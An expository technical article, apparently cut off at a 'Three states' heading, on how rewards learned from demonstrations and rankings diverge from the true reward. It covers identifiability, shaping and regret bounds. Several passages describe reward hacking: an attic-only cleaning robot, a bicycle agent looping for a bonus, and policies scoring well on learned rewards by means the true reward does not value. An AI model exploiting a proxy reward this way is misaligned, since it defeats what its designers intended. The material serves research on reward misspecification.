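# Learned reward and true reward in reinforcement learning from demonstrations: why predicted returns can mislead policy optimisation

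## What are the learned reward, the true reward and the gap between them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Someone has to write the rule that produces the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where the rule would have to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings and it is not clear how. Engineers often work around this problem by training a neural network to output a reward, using demonstrations, which are recordings of someone or something doing the task. They then train the agent to maximise that output.

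The learned reward is what the network outputs, and the true reward is what the designer wants the agent to maximise. The two can match closely on the recordings but differ on behaviour that the recordings never contained. An agent that receives only the learned reward may well end up producing such behaviour.

### An Atari game without its score

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and earns points for the bricks it breaks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes software that turns such games into reinforcement learning problems, typically using the change in score from one frame to the next as the reward. Researchers who study learned rewards withhold this reward from the learner. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018)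 also blacked out the score on the screen so that the agent could not read it.

A state $s$ is the situation at one moment. In the Atari experiments it is a stack of the last four frames, which show the ball's position and direction. An action $a$ is a joystick move. Ibarz and colleagues repeat each action for four frames, so their agent decides about 15 times a second. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every action in every state, and training changes the policy. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy, for instance over one whole game. A demonstration is a trajectory that the learner receives from elsewhere, sometimes with the joystick moves and sometimes as video alone.

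The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

$$G(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Ibarz and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, so a brick that breaks 100 decisions from now (under seven seconds of play) counts for about 0.37 of a brick that breaks immediately. The return of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the average of $G$ over the trajectories it produces. Summing true rewards gives the true return, and summing learned rewards gives the predicted return.

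There is a second way to write $J$ that makes much of the later argument easier. The visitation distribution $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, who call it the occupancy measure, write the return, up to a constant factor, as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

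The visitation distribution $\mu_\pi$ describes how the policy behaves, and $R$ determines how that behaviour is scored. In Breakout, a policy that bats the ball against the front of the wall has a very different visitation distribution from one that digs a tunnel up the side and sends the ball behind the bricks. A reward network that is accurate on screens from ordinary play may be very inaccurate on screens from tunnelling.

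### The two stages

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe the simplest form of the procedure, called T-REX. The first stage, reward inference, fits a network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ that maps a state to a single number. The second stage, policy optimisation, runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on those numbers and never uses the true reward. The blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* explains that the algorithm receives the usual tuple of state, action, reward and next state, but with $\hat r_\theta(s)$ in place of the environment's reward.

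In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues fit the reward network to little data compared with the amount of optimisation that follows. For each game, they start with 12 recorded playthroughs by a partly trained agent, taken at successive points in its training. For most games, they fit the network to 6,000 pairs of short excerpts from these recordings. They then use proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, to train a policy on the network's output for 50 million frames.

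Robotics researchers still work this way. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a reward model only on successful demonstrations. The model predicts from recent video how the scene should change next if the task is going well, and the reward is high when the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. They score changes rather than progress towards the goal because a robot that has spilled the liquid or dropped the object is no longer at any stage of a successful run, so a progress score for it has no clear meaning. After training the model, they freeze it, standardise its output for each task and train policies on it, including policies for a real robot. Other methods, such as adversarial imitation, keep updating the reward while the policy learns.

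### Rewards that justify and rewards that explain

A recording of play contains no reward, so the reward has to be inferred from the demonstrator's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older approach, looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly so. This requires an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual assumptions: that the demonstrator always takes a best action, that it takes better actions with exponentially higher probability, or that it trades return against randomness in its behaviour.

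When the demonstrator is bad at the task, a reward function that makes the demonstrations look optimal will lead an agent that maximises it well to play badly too. In Brown and colleagues' set of 12 Breakout demonstrations, for example, the best scores 32 points and the average is 14.5. Brown and colleagues say that this kind of reward "justifies" the demonstrations, and they look instead for one that "explains" a ranking of them. Somebody orders the recordings from worst to best, and the network must assign a higher total reward to the better recording in each pair. The learned reward can then be higher for play that is better than the best recording, and the policies that Brown and colleagues trained outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games.

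Ranking also rules out the degenerate solution in which the network outputs zero everywhere. That reward makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, so it fits any demonstration. One pair of unequally ranked recordings is enough to exclude it.

However, ranking also requires recordings of different quality and a way to tell which is better. The ranking doesn't show why one recording is better than another. If the better Breakout recordings have fewer bricks left and also last longer, a network can fit the order by rewarding either cleared bricks or longer play. Ibarz and colleagues tried a hybrid in which the software automatically marks a demonstration clip as better than a clip of the agent's early play. Learning rewards from human preferences, where a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks one, uses the same mathematics as learning them from rankings.

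### From a ranking to a number

That mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. The predicted return $\hat G(\tau)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r_\theta(s)$ over the states of trajectory $\tau$. The model's probability that $\tau_1$ beats $\tau_2$ is a softmax over their predicted returns, $\exp \hat G(\tau_1) / (\exp \hat G(\tau_1) + \exp \hat G(\tau_2))$.

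$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat G(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat G(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat G(\tau_2)}}$$

Suppose the predicted returns are 2 for the first trajectory and 1 for the second. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the predicted probability that the first is better is $7.39 / 10.11 \approx 0.73$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. If the first trajectory was better, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If it was worse, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two predicted returns towards the opposite order. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins.

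The probability depends only on the difference between the two predicted returns, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. When the two excerpts are equally long, as in most of these experiments, adding the same constant to the reward of every state leaves every probability unchanged, so the data do not determine the reward's zero point.

Rankings do not fix the scale of the rewards either. Doubling all the rewards changes the pair above to 4 and 2 and the probability to 0.88, but the order stays the same. If the network already orders all its training pairs correctly, scaling up the rewards always lowers the loss, so their size depends on how long training runs and how strongly it penalises large outputs, not on the points per brick. Ibarz and colleagues note that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues find an exception.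 If labellers err exactly as the formula predicts, and there are infinitely many labels, the frequency of the errors reveals how far apart the returns are. A dozen recordings ranked once are far from meeting those conditions.

The data don't determine these choices, so the experimenters make them. Christiano and colleagues give the predicted rewards zero mean and a constant standard deviation. Ibarz and colleagues set the standard deviation to 0.05 because that value kept training stable. Brown and colleagues pass the Atari rewards through a sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1.

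An arbitrary zero point in the learned reward is often harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a framework paper on language models, notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks outputs in the same order as the true reward. That holds when each output gets one score. But in a game that can end early, adding a positive constant at every step rewards the agent for staying alive, and adding a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly. Ibarz and colleagues' agents avoid this problem because their set-up hides the ends of games and treats play as one continuous episode.

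### Subtracting one return from the other

The reward gap is the predicted return minus the true return for the same behaviour. Returns measured on different scales, such as a predicted return of 3.0 and a Breakout score of 15, must be put on a common scale before one is subtracted from the other. Ibarz and colleagues consider a learned reward perfectly aligned with the true reward if the two have a linear relationship. Brown and colleagues rescale predicted returns to the range of the true returns before plotting one against the other.

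Suppose three demonstrations score 10, 20 and 30 points, and the network predicts returns of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for them. A line through these points converts predictions to scores by multiplying by 20 and subtracting 10. If a newly trained policy has a predicted return of 3.0, that converts to 50 points. If it actually scores 15, the gap is 35 points. The conversion is fitted only to scores between 10 and 30, and the gap depends on which points are used to fit it. Wahi therefore recommends reporting both the predicted and true returns alongside any gap, and suggests also subtracting the starting policy's gap, so that an offset present before optimisation isn't mistaken for damage caused by it.

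*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead defines the gap as the absolute difference between the two rewards at each state and action, averaged over the visitation distribution. This prevents overestimates and underestimates from cancelling, as they do in the gap between returns. Under either definition, the gap depends on the policy as well as the reward network, because a different policy visits different states.

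### What "predicted return for a state" can mean

Saying that a network "overestimates" a state causes confusion because the estimate could be any of three quantities. It may be the learned reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$, which is a single output for a single screen. It may be the predicted return of the trajectory containing the state, which is the sum of hundreds or thousands of these outputs. Or it may be the output of a separate value network, which many reinforcement learning algorithms train in stage two to predict the discounted sum of learned rewards from that state onwards under a particular policy.

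The learned reward and the value of the same screen can differ widely. When the ball is on its way into the tunnel, no brick has broken yet, so the learned reward may be close to zero, but the value is high because a dozen bricks are about to break. When the ball hits a brick while the paddle is stranded at the far side, the learned reward is high but the value is low. The learned reward for a screen also stays fixed once the reward network is frozen, whereas the value changes as the policy improves. Ibarz and colleagues' agent has a separate network that estimates the value of state–action pairs, which it trains on rewards recomputed from the reward model. Such a network inherits the reward model's errors and has errors of its own.

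### Regret, over-optimisation, reward hacking

Regret is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy that training produced. It depends only on true reward, and it can be large when the gap is zero. In Ibarz and colleagues' Breakout experiments, an agent with a reward learned from demonstrations and preference labels averages 85 points, while the same algorithm with the real score as its reward averages 310. The best possible policy scores at least 310, so the first agent's regret is at least 225 points. They caution that the comparison is uneven because the second agent sees the score at every step. They also observe that Breakout scores depend heavily on whether the agent discovers tunnelling, which the human demonstrations lack. An agent that never tunnels could have a perfectly accurate predicted return and still miss the points that tunnelling would earn. Regret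 includes those missed points whatever the cause, whether the network undervalues tunnelling or the agent never discovered it.

Over-optimisation occurs when further gains in predicted return lower the true return. Wahi describes it as an event between two training steps in which the predicted return rises and the independently measured return falls.

Definitions of reward hacking vary. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but whose reward counts only the attic. The robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. This definition is very broad. They prove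 that if all policies are allowed, including stochastic ones, a pair is unhackable only when one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition. The learned reward must correlate with the true reward on the states that some base policy visits, and optimising it must produce a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. This excludes learned rewards that never correlated with the true reward and policies that are mediocre but no worse than the base policy.

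These definitions describe the same behaviour, in which a policy scores well under the learned reward by means that the true reward does not value. This need not appear as over-optimisation because, as Wahi points out, an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the predicted return while the quality of the work stays the same.

### Who can read the true reward?

Each of these quantities except the predicted return includes the true reward, which nobody can look up outside experiments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it unobserved. Christiano and colleagues remark that their method would be useful precisely when there is no reward function to check against. If a designer could compute the true reward for any behaviour, the agent could train on it directly.

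Experimenters get round this by choosing a task that has a score and hiding the score from the learner. They then treat the score as the true reward, though it may not match what a person watching the game would want. Ibarz and colleagues' human labellers penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the Atari score does not do, and the agent learned a passive policy. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. Low scores in those runs are partly due to the difference between what the labellers wanted and what the score measures.

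Most of their runs avoid the problem by using synthetic labels, which a program produces by checking which of two clips has the higher hidden score. A bad result can then have only two causes: the reward network fits the labels poorly, or the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. Human labels add two more, because people make mistakes and may judge clips by different aims from the hidden score. Experiments with synthetic labels are cheap and repeatable, and much of what researchers know about the gap comes from them, but they leave out the part of the gap that comes from human labelling.

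## Why do demonstrations leave the reward undetermined?

Even with unlimited recordings of a perfect Breakout player, a researcher could not work out what reward the player was maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell ran into this problem in 2000, in one of the earliest machine-learning papers on inverse reinforcement learning. A reward of zero everywhere fits any recording, because it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that any constant reward has the same effect. A reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for everything else also fits, and an agent that maximises it copies the demonstrator.

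Ng and Russell chose, from the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the one that most widely separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. This gives a single answer, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for it over the other rewards that fit.

Ranking the recordings from worst to best excludes the zero reward, but many other rewards produce the same order. Some differ from the true reward without changing which policy is best, while optimising others would produce a policy that performs badly under the true reward.

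### Differences that cancel

*Potential-based shaping* is the standard example of a harmless difference. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the potential is 10 at one state and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor is 0.9. Entering that state now earns 9 more than before, and leaving it earns 10 less. If the agent leaves on the next step, the loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If it waits there for one step first, it loses 1 for waiting, discounted to 0.9, and 10 for leaving, discounted to 8.1, so the total change is still zero. A trajectory that starts in the state loses 10 whatever the agent does. The ranking of policies is therefore the same, even though the rewards for individual steps are very different.

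*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. Other bonuses can change which policy is optimal. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly, because the bonus did not penalise riding away again, as a potential would have.

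Shaping can still affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one without shaping that adds the potential to its initial value estimates. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as good initial estimates. Researchers who compare a learned reward with the true one need a distance measure that ignores shaping, or they will count harmless differences as errors.

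The cancellation depends on the discount factor. If the agent in the example above uses 0.5 instead of 0.9 but receives the same shaped rewards, it still earns 9 by entering and loses only 5 by leaving one step later. It then gains 4 from each visit, so it has a reason to keep coming back. The cancellation also depends on the potential at the end of an episode. Skalse and colleagues set it to zero at terminal states, because an agent whose episode ended in the state with potential 10 would otherwise keep the 9.

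### Where the recordings stop

The reward in states that the demonstrator never enters is a much more serious problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that the trajectories of an optimal demonstrator are consistent with any reward in those states that doesn't make entering them better than what the demonstrator did.

For example, suppose a reward function gives 100 for each step the agent stays in an unvisited state, but −1,000 for entering it. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 900 at the moment of entry, so entering has a net return of −100. A demonstrator who can get a return of zero elsewhere will avoid the state, so the demonstrations fit this reward perfectly. But an agent trained on this reward that starts in the state, or enters it by accident while exploring, will learn to stay there, even though the true reward for staying could be anything.

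In principle, a demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who makes none. If the demonstrator takes every action with some probability, unlimited recordings show its policy in every reachable state. But real recordings are limited, and bad mistakes are rare. Under the common Boltzmann model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, so at the standard temperature of 1, an action worth 10 less than the best one is about 22,000 times rarer. A dozen recordings will probably not contain it. The reward network's output for the screens that follow such an action then depends on the network's architecture and training, and on which features accompanied good play in the recordings.

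Two rewards can also give every policy the same expected return in the training environment but different returns once the dynamics change. Suppose a robot's action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One candidate reward gives 10 for reaching A and 0 for B, and another reverses these values. Both average 5, so no demonstration in that environment can distinguish them. If the robot then moves to a floor where the same action leads to A nine times in ten, the first reward averages 9 and the second averages 1.

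A more extreme reward, 1,249 for A and −1,239 for B, also averages 5 during training but about 1,000 on the new floor. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, for any value there is a reward that fits the training data perfectly and has that expected value under the new probabilities. They point out that this particular ambiguity arises only if the reward depends on the next state, not just on the current state and action.

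Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify every change to a reward function that preserves the ranking of all policies in a fixed environment: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. Only the last depends on the transition probabilities, so it may not preserve the ranking when a designer trains in simulation and deploys in the real world.

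### A second environment or a second discount factor

Cao and colleagues calculate exactly how much is missing when the reward depends on the state and action. They assume a demonstrator who trades return against randomness, with a known weight $\lambda$ on the randomness. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the demonstrator's policy and $T(s'|s,a)$ the probability of the next state. Then for any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

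$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy, and $v$ is the demonstrator's value function under that reward. The choice of $v$ is completely free.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values of $v$, one per state.

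An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to, and the policy reflects only the sum. A Breakout player who keeps hitting the bricks at the left edge may value those bricks or may be digging a tunnel. Observing a second player with the same reward but little concern for the future would help distinguish these explanations, because that player would keep hitting the left edge only if the bricks there were worth more.

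Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two demonstrators with the same reward determines it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. Each demonstrator gives an equation of the kind above, and subtracting one from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations for the two value functions. In the example with 100 states, there are 400 equations and 200 unknowns. If the two environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. A known deadline can also determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator's options are varied enough, because the demonstrator has less future to consider just before the deadline.

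These results require more information than most data sets contain. The researcher has to know both discount factors and the demonstrators' degree of randomness, and be sure that the reward is the same in both cases. Recording one person in several kitchens seems more realistic than finding two people whose discount factors are known. Skalse and colleagues also recommend using several environments, since most types of data collected in a single environment leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

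Rankings can also leave the reward undetermined when outcomes depend on chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss of 10. A labeller who never errs will rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action averages −0.5 if the win is worth 9 and +0.5 if it is worth 11, so the ranking doesn't determine which action is best. Asking the labeller to compare gambles instead of single outcomes would resolve the ambiguity.

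### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far the demonstrator has behaved exactly as the learning algorithm assumes, but people don't. The algorithm searches for a reward under which its assumed demonstrator would produce the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward is safe only if the real demonstrator acts as the assumed one would under some reward equivalent to the true one.

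An error in the assumed level of noise doesn't change which policy is optimal under the learned reward. A Boltzmann demonstrator who is twice as consistent as the algorithm assumes behaves just like the assumed demonstrator with all rewards doubled, and doubling all rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

An algorithm that misjudges the demonstrator's patience can learn the wrong reward. Suppose a player with a discount factor of 0.5 can break one brick now or three bricks two steps later. The three later bricks are worth 0.75 to this player, so the player takes the one brick. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would value the later bricks at 2.43, and it can explain the choice only by changing the rewards, for instance by making the early brick worth more than 2.43. A patient agent trained on that reward would also take the early brick, although waiting would have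 given it a higher true return.

The reward is also harder to infer when the demonstrator is still learning. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) describes gridworld experiments with 150 runs for each kind of error. When the algorithm treated a learning demonstrator's behaviour as fixed, the probability it gave to the true reward ended up only slightly above 4%. When it allowed for learning but used a somewhat wrong value for one parameter of the learning process, that probability usually stayed at 20% or more. Brown and colleagues' recordings come from an agent in training, so an algorithm that assumed they all came from one unchanging player would face this problem. Ranking the recordings avoids it by using the agent's improvement as information about the reward.

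It is less clear how much a small error in the model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that an arbitrarily small error can produce a large error in the reward, but only through a rather adversarial construction that is unlikely to occur in practice. Under additional assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This is encouraging if the demonstrator can be modelled fairly accurately, though one of the assumptions sets aside the ambiguity that exists even with a perfect model.

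### Can behaviour reveal irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a demonstrator's mistakes and reward cannot both be learned from the same data without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. Observers see only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce that same behaviour.

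A player who keeps the ball in play for ten minutes may want points and be good at getting them, or may want to lose and be very bad at it. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every action the same, so watching the player in more games cannot separate the two explanations, which makes this ambiguity worse than the kind that a second environment resolves.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. But the reversed explanation needs hardly any more code than the original. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to behave in the observed way, or cares only about performing each action as it comes. A realistic account of human biases is longer. Armstrong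 and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy an agent adopts, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible explanation could be the shortest in some languages, but they argue that no reasonable language would have this property. A stronger objection is that researchers don't have to consider every conceivable planner. They have inferred particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences, and the linear bound in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* applies when the assumed planner is close to the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such restrictions work, but argue that they have to come from outside the observed behaviour. They suggest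 that people already share many of the necessary assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

Their theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a sensible model of a Breakout player to fail, though it does mean that a good fit to the recordings cannot confirm the model. Rankings provide useful extra evidence, but using them also requires assuming that the labeller places the better recording first.

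### Preferences that follow regret

Knox and colleagues doubt the usual assumption that labellers prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. In a game where the player loses 1 point per step until reaching a goal, every two-step clip has a summed reward of −2, whether the player walks towards the goal or away from it. Yet most people would prefer the clip in which the player walks towards it.

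Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much return its decisions gave up compared with the best possible play. When the game involves no chance, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{summed reward} + V^*(\text{end})\right),$$

where $V^*$ is the best return obtainable from a state. If the goal is five steps away, the start is worth −5. Two steps towards the goal lead to a state worth −3, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. Two steps away lead to a state worth −7, and the regret is 4. Putting these regrets into the Bradley–Terry formula with a minus sign gives the better clip a 98% chance of winning, whereas summed reward gives it 50%.

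Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The subjects steered a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties for each cell of road. They first learned the rules and practised, with the points expressed as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

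The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 on held-out data, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model assigned people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57% on average, and the summed-reward model assigned them 54%, so even the better model leaves much of what people chose unexplained.

The regret model also produced a near-optimal policy more often when both models learned from small sets of about 18 to 91 preferences. With 181 or more, both models always produced one. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which without them had performed worse than a policy that moves at random. In another test, on 100 randomly generated grids, each model learned from artificial preferences that followed its own assumption exactly, and the regret model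 did better at every size of data set.

This is good evidence that the choice of preference model matters, but it comes from a small task whose payoffs the subjects had just learned. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less plausible for a labeller who doesn't know the game well.

The two models are also closely related. In a deterministic task without discounting, the negative of a clip's regret equals its summed reward after potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. A flexible network trained with the summed-reward model could therefore learn this shaped reward and still rank policies correctly, apart from the undetermined constant. In the delivery task, however, the learned reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as road surface and coins, and it cannot represent the distance to the destination. This limitation probably accounts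 for part of the summed-reward model's disadvantage.

### A simple reward or a simple demonstrator

Since some assumption is unavoidable, it makes sense to ask which is least restrictive. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two assumptions for systems that learn to answer questions from examples of correct answers. The first limits the set of possible demonstrators. The second limits the set of possible rewards, which determine whether an answer is correct, but allows any demonstrator.

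A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation. The rule for correctness can be fairly simple even if a student's way of choosing among them is not. Suppose there are three questions with ten correct answers each, and for each question every demonstrator picks at random from some subset of the correct answers. One reward is then compatible with more than a billion different demonstrators. But a single reward is enough to cover any given demonstrator, since it can give 1 to every answer that the demonstrator might produce and 0 to the rest. Joshi and colleagues conclude that when the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small set of rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a small set of demonstrators.

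The choice of assumption affects which algorithm works. Language-model developers usually train on demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail when the only assumption is that the set of possible rewards is limited, because maximum likelihood fits the model to the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers. Their alternative algorithm succeeds, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rewards. If the reward is a neural network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each, that logarithm is at most $32N$.

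Their algorithm can succeed without identifying the true reward because it only has to answer new questions of the same kind about as well as the demonstrator does. An agent meant to outperform its demonstrator, as Brown and colleagues' Atari policies did, needs a reward that is also accurate for behaviour the demonstrator never showed.

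## How does an error in the learned reward become a worse policy?

Every learned reward is wrong in some states. How much harm an error does depends on which policies it favours, so one error can ruin the agent's policy while another of the same size does no harm.

### Splitting the regret

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true return and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training produces. Let $J$ be the true return and $\hat J$ the predicted return, on a common scale. Adding and subtracting the predicted returns of both policies splits the regret into three terms:

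$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best policy}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{difference in prediction}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overrating of the chosen policy}}$$

Suppose the best Breakout policy digs tunnels and scores 300 points, but the demonstrations contain no tunnelling and the network predicts only 200 for it. The optimiser chooses another policy, with a predicted return of 250 and a true return of 80. The regret is 220 points, the sum of 100 for underrating the best policy, −50 for the difference between the two predictions, and 170 for overrating the chosen policy.

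The difference in prediction, the middle term, is negative here because the optimiser found a policy with a higher predicted return than the policy with the highest true return. If the optimiser finds the policy with the highest predicted return, the middle term is always zero or negative, so all the regret comes from errors in the predictions. More optimisation doesn't necessarily reduce the regret. If further training raises the predicted return to 280 while the true return stays at 80, the middle term falls to −80, the overrating rises to 200, and the regret is still 220.

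### If the error is small in every state

Suppose the learned reward is off by at most $e$ in every state. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted errors add up to at most $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = e/(1-\gamma)$. The network can underrate the best policy by that much and overrate the chosen one by that much, so if the optimiser succeeds,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

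For $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, so an error of a tenth of the reward's range can lower the agent's return by a fifth of its range.

An agent can lose that much. Say it has to choose one of two states and stay there forever. The true reward is 0.2 in one and 0 in the other, but the network outputs 0.1 for both. The agent has no reason to prefer either state, and if it settles in the state with zero reward, it loses 0.2 at every step, or 20 in total.

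*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) uses this bound to show when an agent is guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than $2e/(1-\gamma)$ plus an allowance for imperfect optimisation. This allowance depends on how far the agent's behaviour differs from the best policy's. It is unnecessary if the optimiser finds the policy with the highest predicted return, because the middle term of the regret is then at most zero. With the numbers above, the guarantee does not apply if the demonstrator is within 20 of the best possible return, although the agent may still do better.

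Their proof also contains a tighter bound, which replaces $2e$ with the highest error minus the lowest. If the learned reward is too high by between 0.05 and 0.15 in every state, the regret is at most 10, whereas the simpler formula gives 30. A reward that is exactly 0.1 too high everywhere causes no regret, provided the agent can't change how long the episode lasts.

### If the error is small only on average

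Nobody can check the reward in every state of Breakout. Training keeps the error small on average over the states in the data, but a policy may visit those states in very different proportions. (Rankings give even weaker control, because errors in individual states can cancel within a recording.)

Let $d_{\text{data}}(s)$ be the share of the data that comes from state $s$, and $d_\pi(s)$ the share of a policy's discounted visits that it makes to $s$. The policy's average error is then

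$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)| = \sum_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\text{data}}(s)}\; d_{\text{data}}(s)\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)| \;\le\; C\,\bar e,$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio of policy visits to data visits in any state, and $\bar e$ is the average error on the data. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ converts this into a limit on the error in the policy's return. If $C$ is large enough for both the best policy and the chosen one, the regret is at most

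$$\frac{2\,C\,\bar e}{1-\gamma},$$

as *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data* (2022) proves.

The ratio $C$, called the concentrability coefficient, is 1 when a policy visits every state as often as it appears in the data. With an average error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 20, as before. If the policy makes a tenth of its visits to a state that makes up a thousandth of the data, $C$ is at least 100 and the bound is at least 2,000. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so such a bound is useless. If the policy visits a state that is not in the data, $C$ is infinite.

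Training in a learned simulator adds another source of error, because the simulator may predict the wrong next state. *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data* includes a term for this error in its bound, with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. At a discount factor of 0.99, an error in the simulator therefore counts 100 times as much in the bound as an equal error in the reward. The term doesn't apply to Atari agents that train in the real game.

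### Three states
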